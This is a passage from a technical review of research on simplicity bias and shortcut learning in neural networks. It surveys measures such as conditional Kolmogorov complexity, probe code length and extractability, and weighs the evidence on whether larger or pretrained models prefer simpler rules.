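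Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) give the best-known statement of the claim, which they call the simplicity bias hypothesis, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*: "the bigger the model, the stronger the bias". They propose it as one reason why different models come to represent data in similar ways, and support it by citing other work, including that of Goldblum and colleagues. Their own measurements are of similarity between models, where two models count as similar if they agree on which items in a dataset are closest to one another. Among 78 vision models, those that performed better across a range of tasks were more similar to one another.

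Simplicity bias would help explain this, but so would two other causes that Huh and colleagues propose: few representations work well for many tasks at once, and larger models are better able to reach the best one. Their results don't distinguish between the three causes. The 2025 paper *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* also credits earlier work with the finding and says only that larger models "seem to introduce an additional simplicity bias".

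Wilson makes the fullest case, arguing that larger trained models are easier to compress and that a very flexible model can still strongly prefer simple solutions. He illustrates the second point with a polynomial that has many terms and a penalty on each term that rises with its order. The polynomial fits a straight line when the data lie on one and uses higher-order terms only when the data require them. The example shows that flexibility and simplicity are compatible, but because the penalty is set by hand, it gives no reason to expect that adding terms strengthens the preference for simple solutions.

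Wilson cites two measurements for the effect of size. One is the GPT-3 result, from a study that he co-wrote. The other concerns effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of parameter combinations that the training data pin down:

effective dimensionality = the sum over all directions of λ ÷ (λ + α).

Each λ measures how sharply the training error curves upwards when the parameters move in one direction. The constant α is unrelated to the exponent above. With α = 1 and three directions whose λ values are 100, 10 and 0.1, the sum is about 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.09, or 2. The third direction adds little to the sum because the parameters can move a long way along it with little effect on the error. A model with many flat directions like this takes fewer bits to store, since most of its parameters need little precision.

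In the measurements that Wilson cites, larger models had lower effective dimensionality after training, but only past a certain size. As the image network ResNet-18 grew wider, its effective dimensionality first rose, then began to fall once the network was large enough to fit the training data perfectly. Wilson notes that many large language models are not in this regime, because they do not have more parameters than training examples. The measurements are therefore good evidence about wide image networks but weak evidence about large language models, which matter most for the puzzle.

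Wilson's explanation for the trend is also tentative. He suggests that as parameters are added, flat solutions may fill a larger share of the space of good solutions, which would make them easier to find during training. He supports this with earlier results, but calls the reason for the stronger bias an open question.

### Newer language models

Results for models newer than GPT-3 (2020) are more mixed. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and o3, on small invented worlds. A model reads some facts about categories and their members, then proposes hypotheses to explain a set of observations. For example, if the observations are that rats and squirrels are mammals, "all rodents are mammals" explains both. One hypothesis for rats and another for squirrels would explain the observations equally well but less simply.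 The test itself used made-up categories so that models could not rely on what they knew about animals.

Sun and Saparov scored a set of hypotheses by how much work each one does:

quality = average uses per proposed hypothesis ÷ average uses per hypothesis in the simplest answer.

A use is one step in explaining an observation, and a set of hypotheses that fails to explain every observation scores zero. In one example, the simplest answer has three hypotheses, each used three times. A rival answer has five hypotheses with ten uses in total, an average of two each, so its quality is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67.

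With one hypothesis to find and one level of categories, every model was right more than 80% of the time. With several hypotheses and deeper hierarchies, the models often gave answers that explained everything but were not the simplest. GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, but they also found valid answers much more often than the simplest ones.

The three models differ in training as well as size, and finding the simplest answer takes skill as well as preference, so the lead of GPT-5.4 and o3 may not show that more capable models prefer simplicity more strongly. Fine-tuning on similar problems also improved a model with 4 billion parameters without changing its size. The gain was 11% for the shallowest hierarchies and 1.5% for the deepest.

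Newer models can also err towards rules that are too simple. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to ARC puzzles. In these puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must apply the same transformation to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model tried to edit a program for the correct rule so that it reproduced the error. This worked for about half of the errors made by people and by open-weight reasoning models.

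On the puzzles with human-written solutions, the programs that matched people's errors were 19.1% shorter than the correct ones. The editing method tends to shorten programs anyway, so LeGris and colleagues also ran it on correct answers, where it shortened programs by 5.2%. In one puzzle, the correct program tries eight rotations and reflections and picks the one that fits. Some people apparently used the same reflection every time, which made fourteen lines of the program unnecessary.

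The reasoning models also oversimplified, and how much they did so depended on their reasoning effort. A model's apparent preference for simple rules can therefore change while its parameters stay the same, which makes it harder to attribute a difference between two reasoning models to their size.

### Changing the bias in pretrained vision models

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, directly changed the strength of simplicity bias in CLIP models. In two convolutional versions, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, they replaced ReLU with a smoother function controlled by a parameter β. In a transformer version, ViT-B/16, they rescaled the normalization layers using a factor γ. Lower values of β and γ were meant to strengthen the bias.

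To measure simplicity bias, they blended part of one image into another and recorded how much the model's output changed. They did this separately for low frequencies, which carry gradual changes across an image, and high frequencies, which carry fine detail. The measure is the sensitivity to low frequencies divided by the sensitivity to high ones. The table shows models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10.1 and 10.2 are shifted versions of its test set, and the last column gives accuracy on images that a method called PGD has changed slightly to cause mistakes.

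| Model and setting | Simplicity bias | CIFAR-10.1 (%) | CIFAR-10.2 (%) | Under PGD attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, β = 1.0 | 1.59 | 90.2 | 86.0 | 41.2 |
| ResNet-50, β = 0.7 | 2.39 | 92.3 | 87.2 | 26.6 |
| ResNet-101, β = 1.0 | 0.57 | 91.6 | 86.9 | 33.9 |
| ResNet-101, β = 0.7 | 0.85 | 92.3 | 88.7 | 22.7 |
| ViT-B/16, γ = 1.0 | 3.18 | 93.9 | 89.1 | 21.7 |
| ViT-B/16, γ = 0.9 | 3.31 | 94.7 | 89.3 | 17.3 |

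In each pair, the model with the stronger bias scored 0.2 to 2.1 points higher on both shifted test sets but did much worse under attack. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, the results varied by model. A slightly stronger bias raised ResNet-101's score on unfamiliar data from 27.5 to 30.9. At the same setting, ResNet-50's score on unfamiliar data fell from 27.4 to 27.0, although its score on familiar data rose. ViT-B/16 had its best average score with a weaker bias than it started with.

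These results suggest that a stronger simplicity bias does not always mean more reliance on shortcuts. In the colour and digit experiment, the strongest bias made small networks without pretraining rely on the spurious cue. In pretrained CLIP models, a modest increase in the bias often came with better results on shifted data. But the shifted test sets do not isolate a shortcut, and a smoother curve may affect more than the simplicity bias.

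The study provides little evidence that size has an effect. Before fine-tuning, the deeper ResNet-101 had a slightly stronger bias than ResNet-50, with an average low-to-high ratio of about 0.54 against 0.47. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 had the stronger bias, with a ratio of 1.59 against 0.57.

### The choice of measure

In all these studies, the experimenters chose what counts as simple. The choice may matter little for random networks. Teney and colleagues found that their measures agreed closely, and Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures. But the choice can matter a great deal for individual rules. For example, the rule "answer 1 if an odd number of the seven inputs are 1" can be written as one short sentence or a short program. One of the measures used by Valle-Pérez and colleagues counts the operations needed to write a function as a list of input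 combinations joined by "or". Written that way, the rule needs 64 combinations, the most that any function of seven inputs can need.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) explicitly defines how it measures simplicity in a test for language models. It lists the allowed programs, which print sequences made from three symbols, and assigns each a number of bits. A program that repeats one symbol takes 2 bits for its type and about 1.6 bits for the symbol, or 3.6 in total. One that alternates between two symbols takes about 6.2 bits, because it must specify both symbols and the length of the pattern. The same model could appear to have a stronger or weaker bias towards simplicity if the bits were assigned differently.

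The measures in this section are based on expressions, strings, programs, images or the curvature of the training error. None captures how much information it takes to state a rule in the features a model has learned, so the results do not directly show that larger models prefer rules that are simple in their own features. The two kinds of measure can differ widely. For example, the primes 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 have no obvious short expression in the arithmetic that Goldblum and colleagues used, so a long run of primes would count as complex by their measure. But a language model trained on text that lists the primes many times may need very little extra information to continue them.

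## Measuring complexity by what a model has already learned

Conditional Kolmogorov complexity accounts for what a model has already learned, such as a list of primes that appeared many times in its training data. Like ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, it is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an output, but the program can also use some given information that doesn't count toward its length.

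Take a rule h, such as "label the image by the bird", and a representation R, such as the features that a pretrained image network computes. Then

K(h) = the length of the shortest program that computes h from the raw input,

K(h | R) = the length of the shortest program that computes h when it can also use R.

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) defines K(h) and K(h | R) for any pair of objects. K(h) is the ideal form of raw-input complexity, and K(h | R) is the ideal form of representation-relative complexity, which takes a model's learned features as given.

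The two can be very far apart. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of a sequence that repeats one detailed image, which takes about a million bits to describe. At the start, the whole sequence has a complexity of about a million bits. After one copy of the image, the rest needs only an instruction to repeat it, which takes a handful of bits. For an idealized predictor that no computer can run exactly, there is a limit on the total error it should expect from then on:

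future error ≤ (K(source | past data) + K(n)) × ln 2 + a constant,

where n is the number of observations so far. If the past data are the pretraining data and the future data are the fine-tuning task, the limit depends mainly on conditional complexity. Real networks resemble this predictor only loosely, and they carry forward learned features, not the data themselves.

Two inequalities connect K(h) and K(h | R). First,

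K(h | R) ≤ K(h) + a small constant,

because a program is free to ignore R. Second,

K(h) ≤ K(R) + K(h | R) + small terms,

because one way to compute h from the raw input is to build R and then run the short program that uses it. A representation can therefore lower the cost of a rule by anything from nothing to about K(R). It may lower the cost of one rule much more than another's, so a shortcut can be the simpler rule in pixels and the more complex one in learned features.

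### The invariance theorem and its constant

This dependence on R may look like a technicality, because researchers usually ignore Kolmogorov complexity's dependence on the programming language. They usually justify this with the invariance theorem, under which changing the language changes an object's complexity by at most a constant that is the same for every object.

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains the proof using LISP and Java. Attaching a Java-to-LISP translator to any Java program makes it a LISP program, so complexity in LISP is at most complexity in Java plus the length of the translator. A LISP-to-Java translator gives the same kind of limit in the other direction. The theorem also holds for conditional complexity, according to *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025).

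The constant matters most for short objects, and the rules in the shortcut puzzle may be short. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls the choice of machine "a fundamental problem" for short sequences, since for any chosen sequence, some machine gives it the lowest possible complexity. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to build such a machine by adding a very short command that prints the chosen string to an existing language. Similarly, the bird rule would be very short in a language with a one-letter command for "is this a waterbird?"

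Elmoznino and colleagues consider the worry about languages "often overblown". They argue that a reasonable general-purpose language has no arbitrary commands for particular objects, so translators between such languages are short and the choice of language matters little. In a passage quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov similarly supposed that reasonable choices would give estimates differing by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. However, "reasonable" is difficult to define. One could require a language to have a short translator into some reference language, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference language.

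Marty and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the paper by Elmoznino and colleagues, give the better reply to the shortcut puzzle. They note that the description length in their account depends on the learner, because a learning algorithm can have arbitrary prior knowledge of the task built into its basic operations. A pretrained network is an extreme case. Its features are in effect commands in a language, many of them specific to objects such as birds. Adding those commands to an ordinary language takes about K(R) bits, which can be far more than a few hundred.

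The size of K(R) matters because it limits which orderings can change. Suppose the target rule takes G more bits than the shortcut when both are written for the raw input. R can lower the target's cost by at most about K(R), and it can't raise the shortcut's cost by more than a small constant. So, ignoring small constants,

K(target | R) − K(shortcut | R) ≥ G − K(R).

If G is larger than K(R), the shortcut remains the simpler rule whatever the representation contains. If G is smaller, either rule could be simpler.

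In the invented Waterbirds example, the bird rule took 1,000 bits and the background rule 100, so G is 900 bits. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, which take 400 million bits to store at 16 bits each. The shortest description of its features is probably much shorter, but it would have to be more than 400,000 times shorter to fall below 900 bits. The invariance theorem therefore does not guarantee that the two rules keep their order. It also gives no reason to expect a reversal, because whether the order reverses depends on the features.

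Elmoznino and colleagues' argument holds for comparisons between general-purpose languages, especially for large objects such as whole datasets, but it doesn't apply when a network with millions of learned parameters selects between two short rules.

### What pretraining has already paid for

The second inequality, K(h) ≤ K(R) + K(h | R), can be read as dividing what a network has to learn into useful features, measured by K(R), and a rule that uses them, measured by K(h | R). A network that starts from random parameters has to learn both. A pretrained network already has the features, so fine-tuning only has to supply the rule.

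The bill looks odd for a single rule. No efficient learner would spend millions of bits on features in order to save 900 bits on a rule about birds. The expense makes sense when many rules share the same features. For n rules, the cost of describing all of them with the help of R is at most about

K(R) + K(h₁ | R) + K(h₂ | R) + … + K(hₙ | R).

Suppose R takes 10,000 bits, and each rule takes 1,000 bits alone but 100 bits with R. Using R takes more bits in total for five rules (10,500 against 5,000), but fewer from the twelfth rule onwards (11,200 against 12,000 at twelve). Broad pretraining is like a task with a very large number of rules, whereas Shah and colleagues' networks had only one small task from which to learn features.

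Whether to count K(R) depends on the purpose. Elmoznino and colleagues show that a full description of a dataset must include a description of the learning algorithm. They treat the length of that description as close to zero when the algorithm is a short program such as stochastic gradient descent. For an algorithm that starts from pretrained weights, the description is long and should be counted when measuring what the whole process has learned. But K(R) cancels in a choice between two rules during fine-tuning, because both rules draw on the same R.

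There is some direct evidence on how little extra information a trained model can need to perform a task. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. In the conditional version, the program can use a model's weights without counting them towards its length. Any program that reaches the score this way gives an upper limit on the conditional complexity. To find such limits, Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote Python scripts that contained compressed training examples, a small set of changes to the weights, or a compressed prompt.

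They tested mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, using open models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. At 16 bits per parameter, the smallest model's weights take up about 6 gigabytes, roughly 40,000 times the size of a 151-kilobyte program.

With pretraining alone, models could perform well on the tasks, but reaching their best performance typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems, shortened the programs needed for the same performance by several orders of magnitude. A model can therefore contain most of what a task requires and still need a long program to use it.

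*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) describes changes to a model that often take up less than a kilobyte yet bring it close to the performance of full fine-tuning. This worked only for large models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The result fits the idea that K(h | R) falls as models grow, but the training method also matters.

Both studies measure the complexity of performing a task, which a model might do partly through shortcuts. Neither compares the complexity of a target rule with that of a shortcut, which is needed to resolve the puzzle.

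### How a stronger bias can help or hurt

Once the measure of length is fixed, the strength of the bias can be added separately. Suppose a learner's preference for a rule h, before it considers the data, is proportional to 2^(−βL(h)), where L(h) is the rule's length in bits. The number β is the strength of the bias and corresponds to α in the experiments of Mingard and colleagues. If the target rule and the shortcut both fit the training data perfectly, the data don't favour either one, so

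odds of target over shortcut = 2^(β[L(shortcut) − L(target)]).

The table uses invented lengths. The shortcut always takes 5 bits, and the target rule gets shorter as the learner acquires better features.

| Length of target rule | Chance of target rule, β = 0.5 | Chance of target rule, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 bits | 8% | 0.8% |
| 8 bits | 26% | 11% |
| 5 bits | 50% | 50% |
| 3 bits | 67% | 80% |

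In the first row, the exponent is 5 − 12 = −7 when β is 1, so the odds of the target rule are 1 to 128, a probability of about 0.8%. When β is 0.5, the exponent is −3.5 and the probability is about 8%. Doubling the strength of the bias therefore makes the shortcut more likely in this row. In the last row, the target rule is shorter than the shortcut, so the same doubling raises the target rule's probability from 67% to 80%.

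This removes the contradiction in the four-line argument. Line 1 can be true of β, and line 2 of length in pixels, without implying line 3. A larger model with a stronger bias would rely less on the shortcut if its features made the target rule shorter than the shortcut.

A larger model can be more likely to learn the target rule even if the shortcut is still simpler for it. The odds depend only on β multiplied by the difference in length between the two rules. A small model with β = 0.5 and a 12-bit target rule has an 8% chance of learning that rule. A larger model with β = 1 and an 8-bit target rule has an 11% chance, even though its bias is twice as strong. If the target rule had shrunk only to 9 bits, the larger model's chance would have been 6%. While the shortcut remains simpler, a larger model improves only if the difference in length shrinks by a larger factor than β grows.

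A larger model can rely less on a shortcut even if the shortcut is still simpler for it than the target rule. This may better describe the paraphrase results, where large models did better on misleading pairs but still got most of them wrong.

Pretraining can also reduce the complexity of shortcuts. A network pretrained on photographs learns features for water and forest as well as for birds, and a language model learns to detect repeated words. Suppose pretraining reduces the target rule from 12 bits to 3 and the shortcut from 5 bits to 1. The target rule's chance is still only 33% when β is 0.5 and 20% when β is 1. A drop in the target rule's complexity is therefore not enough to predict better generalization, which depends on its complexity relative to the shortcut's.

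*Representation biases* (2025) describes a related effect in trained networks, whose representations tend to favour the features learned first, usually the simpler ones. Pretraining a network on the hard feature narrowed the gap between the hard and easy features in its representation, but learning order did not fully explain the difference. Prior training can therefore change how strongly a network represents each feature without making the harder feature the more strongly represented one.

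The example is greatly simplified. Real learners choose among many more than two rules and often mix them. Sometimes their training data contradict the shortcut, and the resulting errors also count against it. No one has shown that fine-tuning follows this formula with a known β. The example is meant to show that a stronger bias toward simplicity is compatible with less use of shortcuts.

### The same effect in a linear learner

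The odds formula assumes a preference for short rules. In a simple linear learner, a similar preference comes out of the training procedure itself.

Let each training example have a label y of +1 or −1, a target feature t and a shortcut feature s. In training, t and s both equal y. The representation contains the target feature at scale a and the shortcut feature at scale b, so the learner receives the two numbers (at, bs). It computes

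output = w₁at + w₂bs,

where w₁ and w₂ are adjustable weights. To output y on every training example, the weights must satisfy

w₁a + w₂b = 1.

Infinitely many pairs of weights do so. One uses only the target feature, another only the shortcut, and the rest combine them. A minimum-norm learner picks the pair with the smallest w₁² + w₂², which is

w₁ = a / (a² + b²) and w₂ = b / (a² + b²).

Gradient descent finds this pair without an explicit instruction to keep the weights small. Every training input is either (a, b) or (−a, −b). If the weights start at zero, each step moves them along the line through (a, b), and only one point on that line fits the data.

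The target feature contributes w₁a to the output, so its share is

a² / (a² + b²).

With scales a = 1 and b = 3, the target's share is 10%, and on a new example where the two features disagree, the output follows the shortcut. With a = 3 and b = 1, the share is 90% and the output follows the target feature. Only the scales in the representation differ between the two cases, while the training data, labels and learning procedure are the same. Pretraining could change the scales this way by making bird features more prominent than background features.

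Changing the penalty shows what happens when the bias gets stronger. If the learner minimizes |w₁|^p + |w₂|^p, with p greater than 1, the ratio of the two contributions becomes

target contribution ÷ shortcut contribution = (a/b)^q, where q = p / (p − 1).

The ordinary minimum-norm learner has p = 2 and so q = 2. Reducing p to 1.5 raises q to 3, which concentrates the output more on the feature with the larger scale. The target's share falls from 10% to about 4% with scales (1, 3) and rises from 90% to about 96% with scales (3, 1).

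If a rule's length L is −log₂ of its feature's scale, the ratio equals 2^(q[L(shortcut) − L(target)]), which is the earlier odds formula with q in place of β. The ratio describes how the learner divides its output between the two features, whereas the odds formula gave the chance of choosing one rule or the other.

Fine-tuning can also change a deep network's features, and the scales are then no longer fixed. The linear result is most useful when only the final layer is trained or when fine-tuning changes the features very little.

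### Measures that researchers can compute

K(h | R) is uncomputable too, so experimenters need a substitute. The linear learner suggests one, the norm in a learned kernel. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and here it multiplies their features together and adds up the results:

k(x, x′) = R(x) · R(x′).

The complexity of a rule is then the smallest sum of squared weights that reproduces it from those features. With scales (1, 3), the target rule has complexity 1 and the shortcut has complexity 1/9. With scales (3, 1), these values swap. Like gradient descent, this measure is sensitive to how prominent each feature is. However, it is not a number of bits, and it has no finite value for a rule that no weighted sum of the features can express, even if one more layer could compute that rule easily.

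Usable information ignores prominence and counts only how well a feature can be predicted. Researchers first choose a family of allowed predictors, for example all linear classifiers. Then

usable information = average loss of the best predictor without R − average loss of the best predictor with R,

where the loss is the number of bits needed to correct each prediction. Restricting the predictors is essential. In principle, the internal features of a transformer preserve everything in its input, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues note, so a measure that allowed unlimited processing would rate every layer as equally informative.

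In the linear example, the target feature and the shortcut each give one full bit of usable information, whether the scales are (1, 3) or (3, 1), because a perfect classifier exists for each. Usable information therefore stays the same when the scales are swapped, even though the swap reversed the learner's choice. It shows whether a given kind of classifier could use a feature, but not how many examples the classifier needs or how complicated it has to be.

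Probe code length accounts for both how well a probe predicts a property from a model's features and how much effort that takes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those features while the model stays fixed. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces the probe's accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the features. In the online version, sender and receiver use a simple code for the first few labels, train identical probes on them, and use the probes' predictions to encode the next batch in fewer bits. They then retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat.

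Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and the first 100 take 100 bits to encode. If the features make the property easy to read, the probe trained on those 100 might need 0.2 bits per label for the next 100, and a retrained probe might need 0.1 bits for each of the other 800. The total is 100 + 20 + 80 = 200 bits. If the features make the property harder to read, the later batches might take 0.9 and 0.4 bits per label, for a total of 510 bits. After training on all 1,000 labels, both probes might reach the same 0.1 bits per label, so their final accuracy would not show the difference.

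At that final rate, the labels alone take 100 bits. Subtracting this from each total leaves 100 bits and 410 bits, which Voita and Titov interpret as the number of bits needed to describe the probe. A feature is more extractable when a classifier needs less data and effort to read it. In one layer of an older language model, ELMo, probes predicted randomly assigned word tags more accurately than real parts of speech, but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 kilobits for the real ones.

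Marty and colleagues estimate L(p) by the same subtraction, but their networks start from random parameters, so their estimate measures how complex a rule is for an untrained learner. The complexity measured with the probe is closer to K(h | R), because the probe starts with R.

Probe code length doesn't include the bits needed to describe R, which is appropriate for this purpose. It also depends on the probe. Voita and Titov's conclusions held across ten probe settings on one task. But in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) compared 28 tasks and found that the best kind of probe varied considerably with the task and the representation. They therefore treat the representation and the probe as one model, and score it by the probability it gives to the labels, averaged over the probe's possible settings. This score falls if the probe is too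 simple to explain the labels or so flexible that it could have explained almost any labels. They then compare representations, using the best probe for each.

The choice of probe matters when predicting the results of fine-tuning. A linear probe might give the target rule a high complexity score even though the whole network could learn the rule from a few examples during fine-tuning. The most relevant probe would be the procedure that will train the model, with the same starting weights and trainable layers.

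Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, start from the same two-part total as Marty and colleagues: the length of a program plus the bits needed to describe the data with its help. Among programs that run within a time limit T, they pick the one with the smallest total. Epiplexity is the length of that program. The remaining bits are the part of the data that looks random to anyone limited to that much computing time.

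Kolmogorov complexity has no such limit, which can make it a poor guide to what training achieves. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned only from the rules of each game and its own play. A short program that reran its training would eventually reproduce its network, so K(R) is small, and by the inequalities above R can save only a few bits on any rule. In practice, the trained network saves an enormous amount of computation, which a formal account based only on K(h | R) would miss.

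Finzi and colleagues show how much the limit matters with cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict the result of 48 steps. The rules are all equally easy to write down. The models quickly learned to predict the result under rule 15 but made no progress under rule 30. Under rule 54, they improved slowly and learned a great deal of structure.

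Epiplexity was low for rule 15 because there was little to learn, and for rule 30 because the models couldn't learn what was there. A low value alone therefore does not mean that a rule is easy. To compare a target rule with a shortcut, researchers would also need to look at the part of the data that remained unpredictable.

Finzi and colleagues define a version of epiplexity conditional on a given model, which would measure what a dataset adds for a particular pretrained network, but they do not focus on it. Epiplexity, conditional or not, measures how much structure a model learns from data, regardless of whether that structure is useful for a given task, so a dataset could score highly because of an elaborate spurious feature.

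They usually estimate epiplexity from the area between a model's training loss curve and its final loss, the same subtraction used for probes. They warn that this is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper limit from another, and the difference need not be a limit on anything. A stricter method trains a second model on data generated by the first and counts the bits needed to guide it. This takes two to ten times as long and typically gives values several times smaller, though the two methods mostly rank datasets similarly.

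Applying any of these measures to the shortcut puzzle requires separating the two rules, because both fit the labels in the original training data. Marty and colleagues made a separate dataset for each feature, shuffling all the other features so that only one could predict the label. One could do the same with a pretrained model by measuring the complexity of the bird rule on images where the background doesn't predict the label, and the complexity of the background rule on images where the bird doesn't. If the difference between the two shrinks or changes sign as models grow, that would support the account directly.

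## Tests of whether ease of extraction predicts which rule a model adopts

If a pretrained model adopts whichever rule takes the fewest extra bits, measuring those bits before fine-tuning should predict how the model behaves afterward. A few groups have tested this or something close to it. Most of their results agree with the prediction, but they provide far too little evidence about model size to resolve the puzzle.

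### Adding up a classifier's surprise

The main measure in these tests is prequential code length, the online version of probe code length. A classifier predicts each block of labels after training only on the earlier blocks, and the code length is its total surprise. When it gives the correct label a probability q, its surprise is −log₂ q bits. A coin-flip guess adds 1 bit, as does each yes-or-no label in the first block. A correct prediction made with 99% confidence adds 0.014 bits, and a wrong one made with the same confidence adds 6.6 bits. Memorizing old labels doesn't shorten the code, because the classifier has to predict each new block before training on it.

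Voita and Titov also tried a method that counts the bits in the probe's weights directly. In their ELMo comparison, it gave 163 kilobits for the real parts of speech and 267 for the random tags. The online version gave the same ordering, so the result doesn't seem to depend on how one accounts for the probe's complexity.

### Code length and counterevidence

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) uses code length to explain why BERT relies on word overlap even though it encodes a better feature. Probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's representation with more than 90% accuracy, which should be enough to tell apart two sentences with the same words in a different order. The training data do not fully explain this reliance either, because about 10% of the training pairs with high overlap contradict the shortcut.

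Their hypothesis was that two things decide which feature a model uses: how extractable the target feature is compared with the spurious one, and how much counterevidence the training data contain. Counterevidence here means examples where the spurious feature appears without the target feature and the label is "no". They defined

relative extractability = code length of the spurious feature ÷ code length of the target feature,

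so a value above 1 means that the target feature is the easier one to extract. They measured each code length on data labelled for that feature. They also let the whole network train, instead of fitting a probe to fixed features, so the measurement used much the same procedure as the fine-tuning it was meant to predict.

They first tested a small network, with no pretraining, on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2, and its code length was about 0.4 kilobits. The code lengths of the four target features were

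- 0.29 kilobits for "the sequence contains a 1",
- 175.74 for "the sequence begins with a repeated number",
- 242.20 for "two neighbouring numbers are the same", and
- 397.64 for "the first number equals the last".

With the easiest target, the network made no errors on counterexamples once they made up 0.1% of the training data (200 of 200,000 examples). It kept making errors with the hardest target even when a large share of the training data contradicted the shortcut.

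The two longest code lengths should not be taken literally, because they exceed the 200 kilobits needed to send the 200,000 yes-or-no labels with no classifier at all. Lovering and colleagues explain that classifiers trained on the small early blocks overfit and predicted worse than guessing. The figures still rank the targets by difficulty, but the easiest target has a far shorter code length than the other three, so the synthetic test provides little evidence about cases where the difficulties are closer.

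The tests on language models are more informative. Lovering and colleagues generated 20 datasets, each with 2,000 training examples, in which the task was to recognize grammatical sentences. The target was one of three kinds of grammatical rule, such as agreement between subject and verb. The spurious features included sentence length, tense and particular words. For each dataset, they found the smallest share of counterexamples at which the fine-tuned model was almost perfect. They then compared the ranking of the datasets by this share with the ranking by code length. A correlation of −1 in the last column would mean that a more extractable target always needed a smaller share of counterexamples.

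| Model | Target's code length alone | Spurious feature's code length alone | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.74 |
| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.67 |
| Recurrent network with pretrained word vectors | 0.36 | −0.49 | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.50 |

When the target was the easier feature, models could learn it without counterexamples. Without counterexamples, both features fit the training data perfectly, so only the learner's bias could decide between them. Conditional complexity should matter most in this case, and the result matched the account's prediction.

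However, most of the predictive power in the table comes from the spurious feature. For RoBERTa and GPT-2, adding the target's code length barely improved the correlation. One likely reason is that the 20 datasets share only three kinds of target, whose code lengths varied much less than those of the spurious features. The results are good evidence that models readily give up shortcuts that are hard to extract, but weaker evidence that a model will adopt a target feature once pretraining has made it easy to extract. Explaining the puzzle requires the second claim, and only the T5 results give it much separate support.

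As a check, Lovering and colleagues replaced code length with the area under the validation loss curve. The correlation was −0.81 for T5, −0.72 for RoBERTa, −0.64 for BERT and −0.56 for GPT-2, but close to zero (0.02) for the recurrent network. That network could learn the target in only 11 of the 20 datasets, even when nothing competed with it.

Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that ease of extraction causes a model to use a feature. A feature that is common in ordinary text, for example, might be easy to extract, but the model might use it for some other reason. They suggest first training a model on a related task, such as parsing, to change how easily it can extract the feature, and then checking whether its use of the feature changes too.

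### Features that models learn early and prefer late

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, studied how the same kind of contest changes with the amount of pretraining data. They trained RoBERTa models from scratch on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, with three models for each amount, and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which was trained on about 30 billion words.

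Each of the 20 tasks paired one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, every positive training sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contains the word "the", so either rule fits the training data. The two rules give different labels for the test sentences. A score of 1 means that the model always followed the linguistic rule, and −1 means that it always followed the surface rule. Control tasks, in which only one feature predicted the label, tested whether a model could learn each feature.

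Most models passed the controls, but those pretrained on less than 100 million words did badly on two of the linguistic features. Warstadt and colleagues left the failed cases out of the comparison. Passing the controls did not make a model prefer the linguistic rule. To see how far each model was from preferring it, the researchers replaced up to 1% of the 10,000 training sentences with ones that supported only the linguistic rule.

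| Words of pretraining | Helpful sentences at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | It never fully won, even with 100 |
| 10 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | It often won with none |

Even RoBERTa-base chose the surface rule much of the time when it had no helpful sentences. But on tasks where the surface feature was the word "the", it usually chose the linguistic rule, and none of the other models did.

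A relative measure of extractability can explain how a model represents a feature without preferring it. The controls test whether a feature is easy enough to extract for the model to learn it, while the ambiguous tasks test whether it is easier to extract than the competing feature. Suppose that after 100 million words, a linguistic feature takes 120 bits to learn and the surface feature takes 100. The model will pass both controls easily and still prefer the surface rule.

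The next question is why the preference changes with more pretraining. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) measured code lengths in the same models on ten tasks, such as labelling parts of speech and deciding which phrases refer to the same thing. Most of the fall in code length came within the first 100 million words of pretraining data. They had expected a later fall that matched the late change in preference, but did not find one.

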